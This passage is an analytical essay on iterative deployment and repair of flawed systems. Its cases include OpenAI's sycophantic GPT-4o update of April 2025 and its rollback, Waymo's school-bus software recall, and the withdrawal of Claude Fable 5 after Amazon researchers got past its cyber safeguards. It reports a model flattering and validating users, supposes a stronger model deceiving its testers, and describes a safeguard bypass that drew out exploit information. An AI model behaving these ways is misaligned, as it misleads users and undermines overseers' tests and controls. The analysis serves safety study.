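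The stated purpose differs as well. OpenAI says, roughly, that it releases models so that society can get used to them, a reason Microsoft never gave for releasing SQL Server. Letting people adapt doesn't repair the model, but it may make the harm easier to bear, which is the fifth condition. A company that profits from releasing has an obvious interest in this argument, though the argument could still be right.

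Competition could lead companies to release early even without an inherited culture, as it does in the economic model by Arora and colleagues, which contains only costs, prices and customers. Shah (2026), in *Ship It, Then Apologize*, sees a pattern of careless releases and blames incentives. He argues that a company gains from shipping first, while other people bear most of the burden of a withdrawal. He cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into making offensive remarks in 2016 and that Microsoft shut down the same day. He also cites Google's image generator, which drew Nazi-era German soldiers as racially diverse in February 2024; within days Google stopped its generator from depicting people.

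Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides more direct evidence because its written rules take competition into account. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle the risks of increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were missing. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

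Three of the seven people who signed the original GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. Because they had once withheld a model out of caution, a software habit of shipping early seems unlikely to explain the new policy. But the pledge was about pausing development, and a company can keep developing a model without releasing it. The change therefore shows that competition weakened a promise, but not that it brought forward a launch.

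On balance, OpenAI seems to have taken its methods for fixing released models from the software industry, but hosting and competition explain its early releases better than software culture does.

### What real use reveals

Wherever the doctrine came from, the argument for it is strong. It starts with rare failures, which testing is likely to miss and public use exposes. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who tests 10,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it. If the public then has a million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times on the first day.

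Larger tests would help with rare failures, but testers also have to think of what to test. OpenAI's staff had studied political disinformation for years before GPT-3, but users still surprised them with medical spam. The staff also found that standard academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse they saw in practice, so running more of the same tests would not have fixed the problem.

Holding a model back has its own risk, because progress continues meanwhile. Other groups replicated GPT-2 within months. If a careful developer releases nothing for several years, the public and the people who have to write laws and safeguards eventually encounter a much stronger model without having practised on weaker ones.

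Some lessons also seem to carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI credited its experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes code, for some of the safeguards in ChatGPT. It later reported that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The company's figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from lessons learned through public use and how much from its own tests.

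OpenAI made the argument again in July 2026, after an internal model built to work alone for long periods had failed in ways that existing tests did not cover. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. This is good evidence that tests miss some failures. But "deployment" here meant limited, monitored use inside OpenAI, so the case supports trying a model on a few people first. It does not justify a public release without further argument.

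Real use also reveals flaws more slowly as fewer remain. Chang and colleagues model a system with M undiscovered failures, each equally likely to come up in any round of use and repair. If a repair succeeds with probability p, removing every failure takes on average (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) rounds. With 1,000 failures and repairs that always work, that is about 7,485 rounds. The first 500 failures take only about 693 rounds, while the last one takes 1,000 because it comes up on average once in a thousand rounds.

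The paper proposes finding the shared cause behind each error and repairing all the related failures together. If the 1,000 failures fall into ten equal groups, and an attempt to repair a whole group works one time in four, fixing them all takes about 117 rounds on average. Repairing failures one at a time, when each attempt works half the time, takes about 15,000. Both figures are optimistic because the calculations leave out repairs that undo earlier ones. The lower figure also depends on finding groups that really share a cause.

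In practice some failures are much rarer than others, so the last ones take even longer to appear. This delay is tolerable if the rarest failures are harmless, but a developer who learns from use finds out about a disastrous one when it happens.

### Failures one can survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must get a sufficiently powerful AI system right on the "first critical try". Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but he wrote that such a system would kill everyone if its goals conflicted with ours, leaving nobody to correct the mistake. After Slammer, by contrast, administrators could still install the patch they had missed.

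He also argues that the lessons may not carry over to stronger models. Developers can safely make mistakes only with weak models, so they have to learn how to control models from weak ones, then rely on those lessons with a model that can do things the earlier ones couldn't. When a weak model tries to deceive its testers, the testers catch it and the developer trains the behaviour away. A stronger model might behave just as well in the same tests because it has learned what the testers look for.

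Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, made a milder version of the objection. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful behaviour before developers had fully dealt with it. That would be a problem even if every failure were survivable, because a model's failures, like the Slammer worm, can hurt people who never used the product.

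OpenAI conceded part of this in its 2025 statement, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive for future systems". It also accepted that a model's risks might one day be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it said, it might restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had developed. OpenAI didn't say how dangerous a model would have to be to justify these limits, and it referred hard trade-offs to its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing severe risks before release.

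The main reply to Yudkowsky is that increasing capability in small steps makes large surprises less likely. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its failures should be only slightly worse, and the first signs of a dangerous tendency should appear while models are still too weak to do much harm. Developers could also use each generation of models to help test the next.

For this reply to hold, defenders of iterative deployment have to assume either that risk shrinks faster than the size of the step, or that developers learn enough from each step to make the next one safer. Suppose one big jump in capability carries a 10 percent chance of an unrecoverable failure. If ten smaller steps carry 1 percent each, the total is still about 9.6 percent. If the risk instead grows with the square of the step's size, each small step carries only 0.1 percent, and the total falls to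 about 1 percent.

Yudkowsky has to assume that there is a threshold beyond which a failure is final, and that a model's behaviour below it is a poor guide to its behaviour above it. A small step over such a threshold would be as dangerous as a large one. Nobody has evidence from beyond such a threshold. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 gives a little support to each position. Tests made for earlier models missed the new failures, but the company noticed them and could still pause access.

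Developers largely determine how small the steps are. Each version of GPT-2 was two to three times larger than the one before. GPT-3, released the following year, was more than a hundred times larger than the biggest GPT-2. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to the next. More frequent releases might address Trager's concern but not Yudkowsky's, because a model can cross Yudkowsky's threshold before the company releases it.

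## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

The case for iterative deployment depends on developers being able to notice and correct flaws in released models. OpenAI had to do both in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused it to flatter users. On 2 May the company published a detailed account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, compared the account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

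OpenAI called the flaw sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model gave users absurd compliments, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company promised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, changes to when the model saves memories about a user, and "subtle changes" to the way it responds. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but admitted that it still flattered too much and promised a fix.

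Users complained almost immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In more serious conversations, the model reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

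Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI's engineers changed the system prompt, and on Monday they began returning users to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI noticed the flaw and acted on it about two days after completing the rollout, whereas Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years. The flaw was easier to notice because 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and because the flattery showed up in ordinary conversations. OpenAI had done much less about subtler signs. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. He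 asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI went ahead with the April update.

### Changes that looked good separately

An early explanation from an OpenAI employee turned out to be wrong. Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, and that the company had found a fix. Willison compared leaked copies of the two prompts. The old one instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", which seemed an obvious cause, and the new one instructed it to be warm but honest and to avoid baseless flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the problem, and other observers said that wording had been in the prompt for much longer.

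In its account of 2 May, OpenAI traced the cause to post-training, where it combines several reward signals and decides how much each counts. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

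Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6. A new signal based on thumbs-up ratings favours the flattering answer by 1.2 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.8, so training continues to encourage frankness. Now suppose a second change also favours the flattering answer by 1.2 points. This change would have been harmless on its own too, but together the two put the flattering answer ahead by 0.4, and training starts to encourage flattery.

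Apple fixed its "goto fail" bug by deleting a duplicated line that was simply wrong. The thumbs signal, by contrast, is often useful, according to OpenAI, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The problem was how much the signal counted relative to everything else, and no specification gives the correct proportion. Correcting the proportion also wouldn't have changed the weights that training had already produced, so OpenAI would have had to run the post-training again and then check what else had changed.

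Software engineers also run into failures that arise only when two individually harmless changes are combined. They often start diagnosing these by listing everything that has changed since the last good version. OpenAI could do the same, which is probably why it had a plausible cause within a week. This method gave it a cause in the training recipe but did not identify which of the model's weights produced the flattery.

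Even the explanation based on the training recipe is tentative. OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. The company could test these explanations by repeating the post-training with different changes left out. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes would require a separate training run and evaluation for each. The May account reports no such experiment, so the second condition, finding the cause, was only partly met.

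### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had tested the combined model as well as the separate changes, so interactions between the changes do not explain why it approved the release. Results from its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly covered malicious use and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy.

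This gap was avoidable. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) what such a test would have shown and whether preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than adding the missing test.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. It measures thumbs ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product, among other things. The testers liked the update, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return daily. But OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are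 better, so the A/B test was a poor check on this mistake.

OpenAI says that some experienced employees who talked to the model before release felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the team raised the problem outside the formal tests.

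OpenAI's account describes a vague warning that the company overruled, while the newspaper's describes a fairly specific one. Altman's remark about flattery on release fits the newspaper's account better. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than its testers' unease, which it now describes as the wrong decision.

The episode is weaker evidence for learning from public use than it first appears, because some testers had already sensed the problem. The public's main contribution was to persuade the company to take it seriously.

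OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. There is some evidence that its monitoring has improved since. On 6 June 2025 the company announced that it was rolling back an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

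### New instructions, an old version and a new model

OpenAI responded to the flattery in three ways over a little more than three months. The new system prompt took effect fastest. OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm, but the weights still made the model prone to flattery. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that a company cannot simply switch off sycophancy that training has built into a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report on its next major model, likewise says that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does.

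The rollback replaced the updated weights with older ones. This ended the regression in ChatGPT but didn't repair the faulty version. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether the user was a god, and it answered that no evidence supported this in the literal sense. That was reassuring, but a single answer is weak evidence of how often a model flatters people.

OpenAI restored GG, its late-March version, which was also sycophantic, though less so than the April update. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. Going back to an older version would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Administrators who could not install the Heartbleed patch could rebuild OpenSSL without the heartbeat feature and keep the rest. OpenAI had no comparable way to remove the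 flattery from GG and keep the gains in mathematics, because both depended on the same weights.

The only repair came from new training in a different model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. In training it, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The table gives OpenAI's results on a fixed set of messages designed to elicit sycophancy.

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
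|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real conversations, OpenAI found that sycophancy was less common with the fast version than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. The latest GPT-4o was not the withdrawn April version, so the improvement goes beyond undoing that update.

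These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the system card doesn't say whether the scoring method used in training was also used in the tests. If it was, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the scorer, much as the April version had learned to earn a thumbs-up. Outside OpenAI, thezvi saw an improvement over GPT-4o in *GPT-5s Are Alive* but thought the sycophancy "still isn't great".

It is hard to tell whether this repair caused new problems. The fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of prohibited content, threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity. Some users also found GPT-5 cold. But OpenAI changed far more than sycophancy between the two models, so nobody can attribute these differences to the repair alone. Laboratory experiments on targeted repairs can better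 isolate such effects.

OpenAI kept adjusting related behaviour afterwards. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations with people in distress. In March 2026 it trained GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Whatever its cause, this habit resembles HH's tendency to keep a conversation going.

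### What happened before and after GPT-5

Between the rollback and the release of GPT-5, hundreds of millions of people used a model that OpenAI's chief executive had publicly called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The investigation doesn't establish how many of these crises ChatGPT caused or which version each person was using. The April update was in use for five days at most, so it can hardly account for most of them. But if the milder sycophancy of other versions contributed, the rollback left a cause of much of the harm in place, and later patches could not undo the harm already done.

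OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o itself than withdrawing the April update. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests from users, some of whom had grown attached to it (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says these users valued the model's warmth and wanted more time to move their work elsewhere. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

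Developers kept access for longer. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI scheduled the chat version for removal from its API in mid-February but left other variants available. OpenAI plans to shut down two versions, from August and November 2024, on 14 January 2027, according to its list of planned retirements.

### Why OpenAI could roll back

OpenAI could undo the April update within a day because it had kept the earlier version and ran every copy of the new one. Neowin (2025) noted at the update's release that it was available only in ChatGPT and not yet to outside developers through the API. Unlike Microsoft with SQL Server, OpenAI did not have to find the affected machines or persuade their owners to act.

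The same central control had delivered the flaw to everyone within two days. An administrator of SQL Server could postpone an update until others had tried it, but ordinary ChatGPT users could not stay on the March version. Hosting therefore makes it more important to test an update on a small group first and to measure the right things in that test.

Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have forced a rollback if GPT-4o had been an open-weight model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for organisations that want to run a model on their own machines.

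Some people would keep a flawed model if they could. Shortly before GPT-4o's retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described users trying to recreate it. They had to build substitutes because OpenAI had never published the weights. Open weights would have let them keep the original, along with its sycophancy. Open weights would also have protected users from an unwanted update, since a downloaded model changes only when its owner replaces it.

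Even a company that controls every copy of a model cannot fix a flaw by rolling back if every earlier version has it. Sycophancy in general may be such a flaw. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions, some with help from a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. They then sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the first chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. If ordinary sycophancy is this common and has no clear starting date, a developer is unlikely to find a version without it to restore.

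The experiment also suggests that this ordinary level of sycophancy does less harm than many researchers expected. On average, talking to the chatbot moved people away from their initial inclination, apparently because its useful information outweighed its flattery. When the economists told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this effect shrank, and participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In OpenAI's A/B test, by contrast, users preferred the more flattering model. The results may differ because the participants were making set economic decisions, while ChatGPT's users were talking about whatever they liked, including themselves. Because the experiment's results are averages over ordinary decisions, they do not rule out serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

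## Waymo's software fix for passing school buses

Most of the evidence that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o came from OpenAI. There was more independent evidence about the software fix that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, made in November 2025 because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had put cameras on all its buses in 2016 to catch drivers who do this, so it could count violations before and after the fix without relying on Waymo's data.

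Waymo also reported the fault as a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In a recall, a manufacturer declares a safety defect and repairs every affected vehicle. Waymo made the repair by sending its cars new software, so in practice the recall was a software patch that carried legal duties.

### Children in the road

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. The bus also swings out a stop sign on a hinged arm.

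The incident that started the federal investigation happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo with no safety operator came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened its investigation on 17 October. The agency had only one incident on file, but thought there had probably been others because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

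Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* (2025) reports that the district released video of 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November. In one, a car stopped for a student crossing in front of it, then accelerated before the student was out of the road. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes another car passing a bus two days earlier while students were crossing.

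Waymo's engineers had also noticed, in October, that its cars were passing school buses more often than before, and they started looking for the reason. Within weeks, therefore, both the company and outsiders had met the first of the five conditions, that someone must notice the flaw.

### A wrong prediction and a polite habit

Waymo diagnosed the problem in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The driving software constantly predicts what other road users will do next. It also has a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other vehicles with priority. If the software determines that the car is in a bus's way, the car moves off to make room.

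According to Waymo, this feature had not caused such trouble before. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. After the change, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove past the stop arm to get out of the way.

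This was a regression, like the GPT-4o update, but Waymo's diagnosis was more specific than OpenAI's. Waymo could name the release, the change and the feature that the change interfered with.

On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release. Between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in stages. The update gave staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights priority over making room for other vehicles. As Waymo describes it, the fix stopped the wrong prediction from moving the car but did not necessarily correct the prediction. The update also included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, but the notice doesn't specify them.

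Delivering the update was relatively easy because Waymo owns every car. According to the notice, there were no owners to inform and no further schedule to set. Sending the update in stages let Waymo check the fix on some cars first, but left the known defect in the rest for up to twelve days. In its November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD complained that five violations had occurred after the company's reassurances of 5 November. The district's video ends on 14 November, so these five happened during the rollout and are poor evidence about the finished fix.

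### Violations after the fix

The violations continued after the rollout ended. A district spokesperson counted a 20th citation by 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported a total of 24 by mid-January, the latest on 12 January. The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue orders, later listed another incident, from 14 January. It also added one from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

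The fix did not end the violations. It may have made them rarer, but Austin's count is too small to show whether it did. Before the update, the district was recording about 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have recorded twelve in the eight weeks from 17 November to 12 January, and it recorded five. But those weeks included Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If the buses ran in only five of the eight weeks, we would expect seven or eight violations at the old rate, and there would be five or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time.

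NHTSA has a larger count of incidents, most of which happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not found that the fix failed.

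How bad it is that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix depends on the periods it compared. Suppose there were 40 incidents in the two months before the fix was complete and 60 in the ten months after. Then 60 percent came after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 20 to 6. More cars on the road would also push up the later number. But NHTSA had asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If its count covers all of that time, the period before the fix is much longer, and a majority after the fix looks very bad. The public can't check which case is closer because NHTSA's filing treats the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

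Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, something eventually worked, although schools were on summer holiday for part of that time. The November fix is hard to credit because violations continued for four months after it, so later changes seem a likelier explanation.

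### Why cars kept passing buses

Waymo doesn't say in its notice which parts of its system are learned and which are written by programmers, so the evidence doesn't support treating this as an example of a learned system that resists repair. Driverless cars generally use trained models to recognise objects, and often to predict how others will move, but Waymo describes the August change only as a new "method" of prediction. The rule that a car should make room for a bus could easily be ordinary code.

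The best-documented later violation involved a human error. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the 12 January incident from video. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a human remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

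The November fix probably could not have prevented this, because it dealt with cars that moved off to make room for another vehicle, and this car moved off after a person told it there was nothing to wait for. The software may also have been at fault, since the car needed human help to assess a bus with flashing red lights in clear daylight, and Waymo's design let it proceed on one wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

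Perception problems may also explain the violations. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met the district in December to review data it had collected on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company suspected its cars had trouble recognising some buses' signals. Mapping could also be a factor. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varied by location and how it chose which roads to map, but no public evidence links the violations to either.

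Some evidence also suggests that the August release was never the whole problem. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September or later, but the district had recorded 19 violations by then. At least seven of those apparently had another cause, or Waymo had not connected them to the defect. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations "since May 2025". If any of these date from May, they came three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

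The simplest explanation is that several faults caused the same behaviour and Waymo fixed one of them. This also happens in hand-written software, as with the first Shellshock patch, which was similarly incomplete. For the five conditions, this means Waymo found a cause but probably not every cause. The fix may have held for the defect it addressed while other faults still made cars drive past school buses and endanger children.

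### What a recall adds to an update

Waymo could have sent out the same software without telling anyone. On 24 November, a week after the rollout ended, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, Tanya Topka, emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix, whether it would file a recall, and whether it had stopped driving during school hours as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The company calls the recall voluntary, but the timing makes that hard to assess.

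The repair was already complete when Waymo filed the recall, so the recall did not speed it up. An earlier Waymo recall also came after the fix, with a longer gap. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covers software from before a November 2024 release. When a manufacturer owns its fleet and updates it centrally, a recall is useful mainly because it gives other people specific claims to check. Waymo had to state in writing what the defect was, which release caused it, when the company learned of it, and what the new software does differently. Anyone with a camera on a school bus could then check whether the cars now remained stopped. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was also detailed, but OpenAI chose whether to publish it and what to include.

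The regulator can also demand evidence that the public never gets. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked for video of every incident, starting at least 30 seconds before the possible violation. It also asked for renderings of the path the car had planned and the movements it had predicted for others, and an explanation of each decision. Waymo had to list every relevant change to the system since March 2020 and say how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. An outsider would need those encounter figures to turn a count of violations into a failure rate. NHTSA also asked how remote assistants decide that a car may proceed, almost six weeks before the agent in Michigan made that decision incorrectly.

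Failing to answer can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million. Unlike product liability, these powers also don't depend on an injury. But they work slowly. NHTSA opened its query into the fix 354 days after Waymo had finished installing it. If NHTSA finds the fix inadequate, it can seek a new or wider recall.

### Better than human drivers?

Waymo's main defence is that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that no collisions had occurred in these incidents, that the cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country, and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

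Human drivers set a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo, four of them before it did. But the totals of 10,000 violations by everyone else and two dozen by Waymo are not comparable, because Waymo's fleet is small. Over a 36-week school year, 10,000 violations is about 280 a week, and Waymo's 1.5 a week is roughly 0.5 percent of that. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars therefore did better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than about 0.5 percent of all encounters with stopped buses in Austin. The share would have to be higher if human violations had already fallen, as Peña's statement implies. He did not give Waymo's share of encounters in Austin.

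An assistant chief of the district's police said in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that about 98 percent of people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second one. Waymo received more than twenty. The comparison is a bit unfair to Waymo, which collects the tickets for a whole fleet, while most people meet only a few stopped buses in a semester. But all the cars run essentially the same software, so a ticket for one of them is a warning about the rest.

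Whether the harm in the meantime was bearable, the fifth condition, is therefore disputed. Nobody was hurt in the school bus incidents. A Waymo did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, but apparently no school bus was involved. The district thought the risk was too high and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while its buses were running. Waymo declined, saying its fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

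A reasonable argument for declining to pause is that if Waymo's cars pass fewer buses than human drivers do, sending their passengers back to human drivers would make children less safe. But Waymo had not backed up that comparison with a rate for Austin. A pause would also have kept Waymo from collecting evidence about the fix in traffic, although it could have tested the cars around parked buses or with safety drivers on board.

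Waymo has accepted such a restriction in another case. After problems around construction zones in 2026, it limited freeway driving until it had found and addressed the causes, according to its later recall report to NHTSA (Waymo, 2026). It began updating the cars on 16 June and started returning them to freeways nine days later.

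## Claude Fable 5: withdrawn over a bypass and returned with a new filter

NHTSA let Waymo's cars keep driving while it investigated them, but the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its language model Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after release. The government acted because researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Fable 5 returned 19 days later with a new safety classifier.

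Anthropic had released the model under two names on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, used the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic relied on the safeguards to keep those abilities from the public while offering everything else the model could do.

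### From warning to withdrawal

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the problem with senior officials on 11 June. Amazon found the gap within two days of the release, although Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards beforehand.

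At 5:21 pm on Friday, Washington time, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls the order the first known US use of export controls against a particular leading AI model.

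On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, withdrew the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Bove (2026) reported the next day that Fable 5 was back worldwide.

### The dispute over the bypass

Both sides agree that Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the technique got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The sides disagree about how much this would have helped an attacker and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

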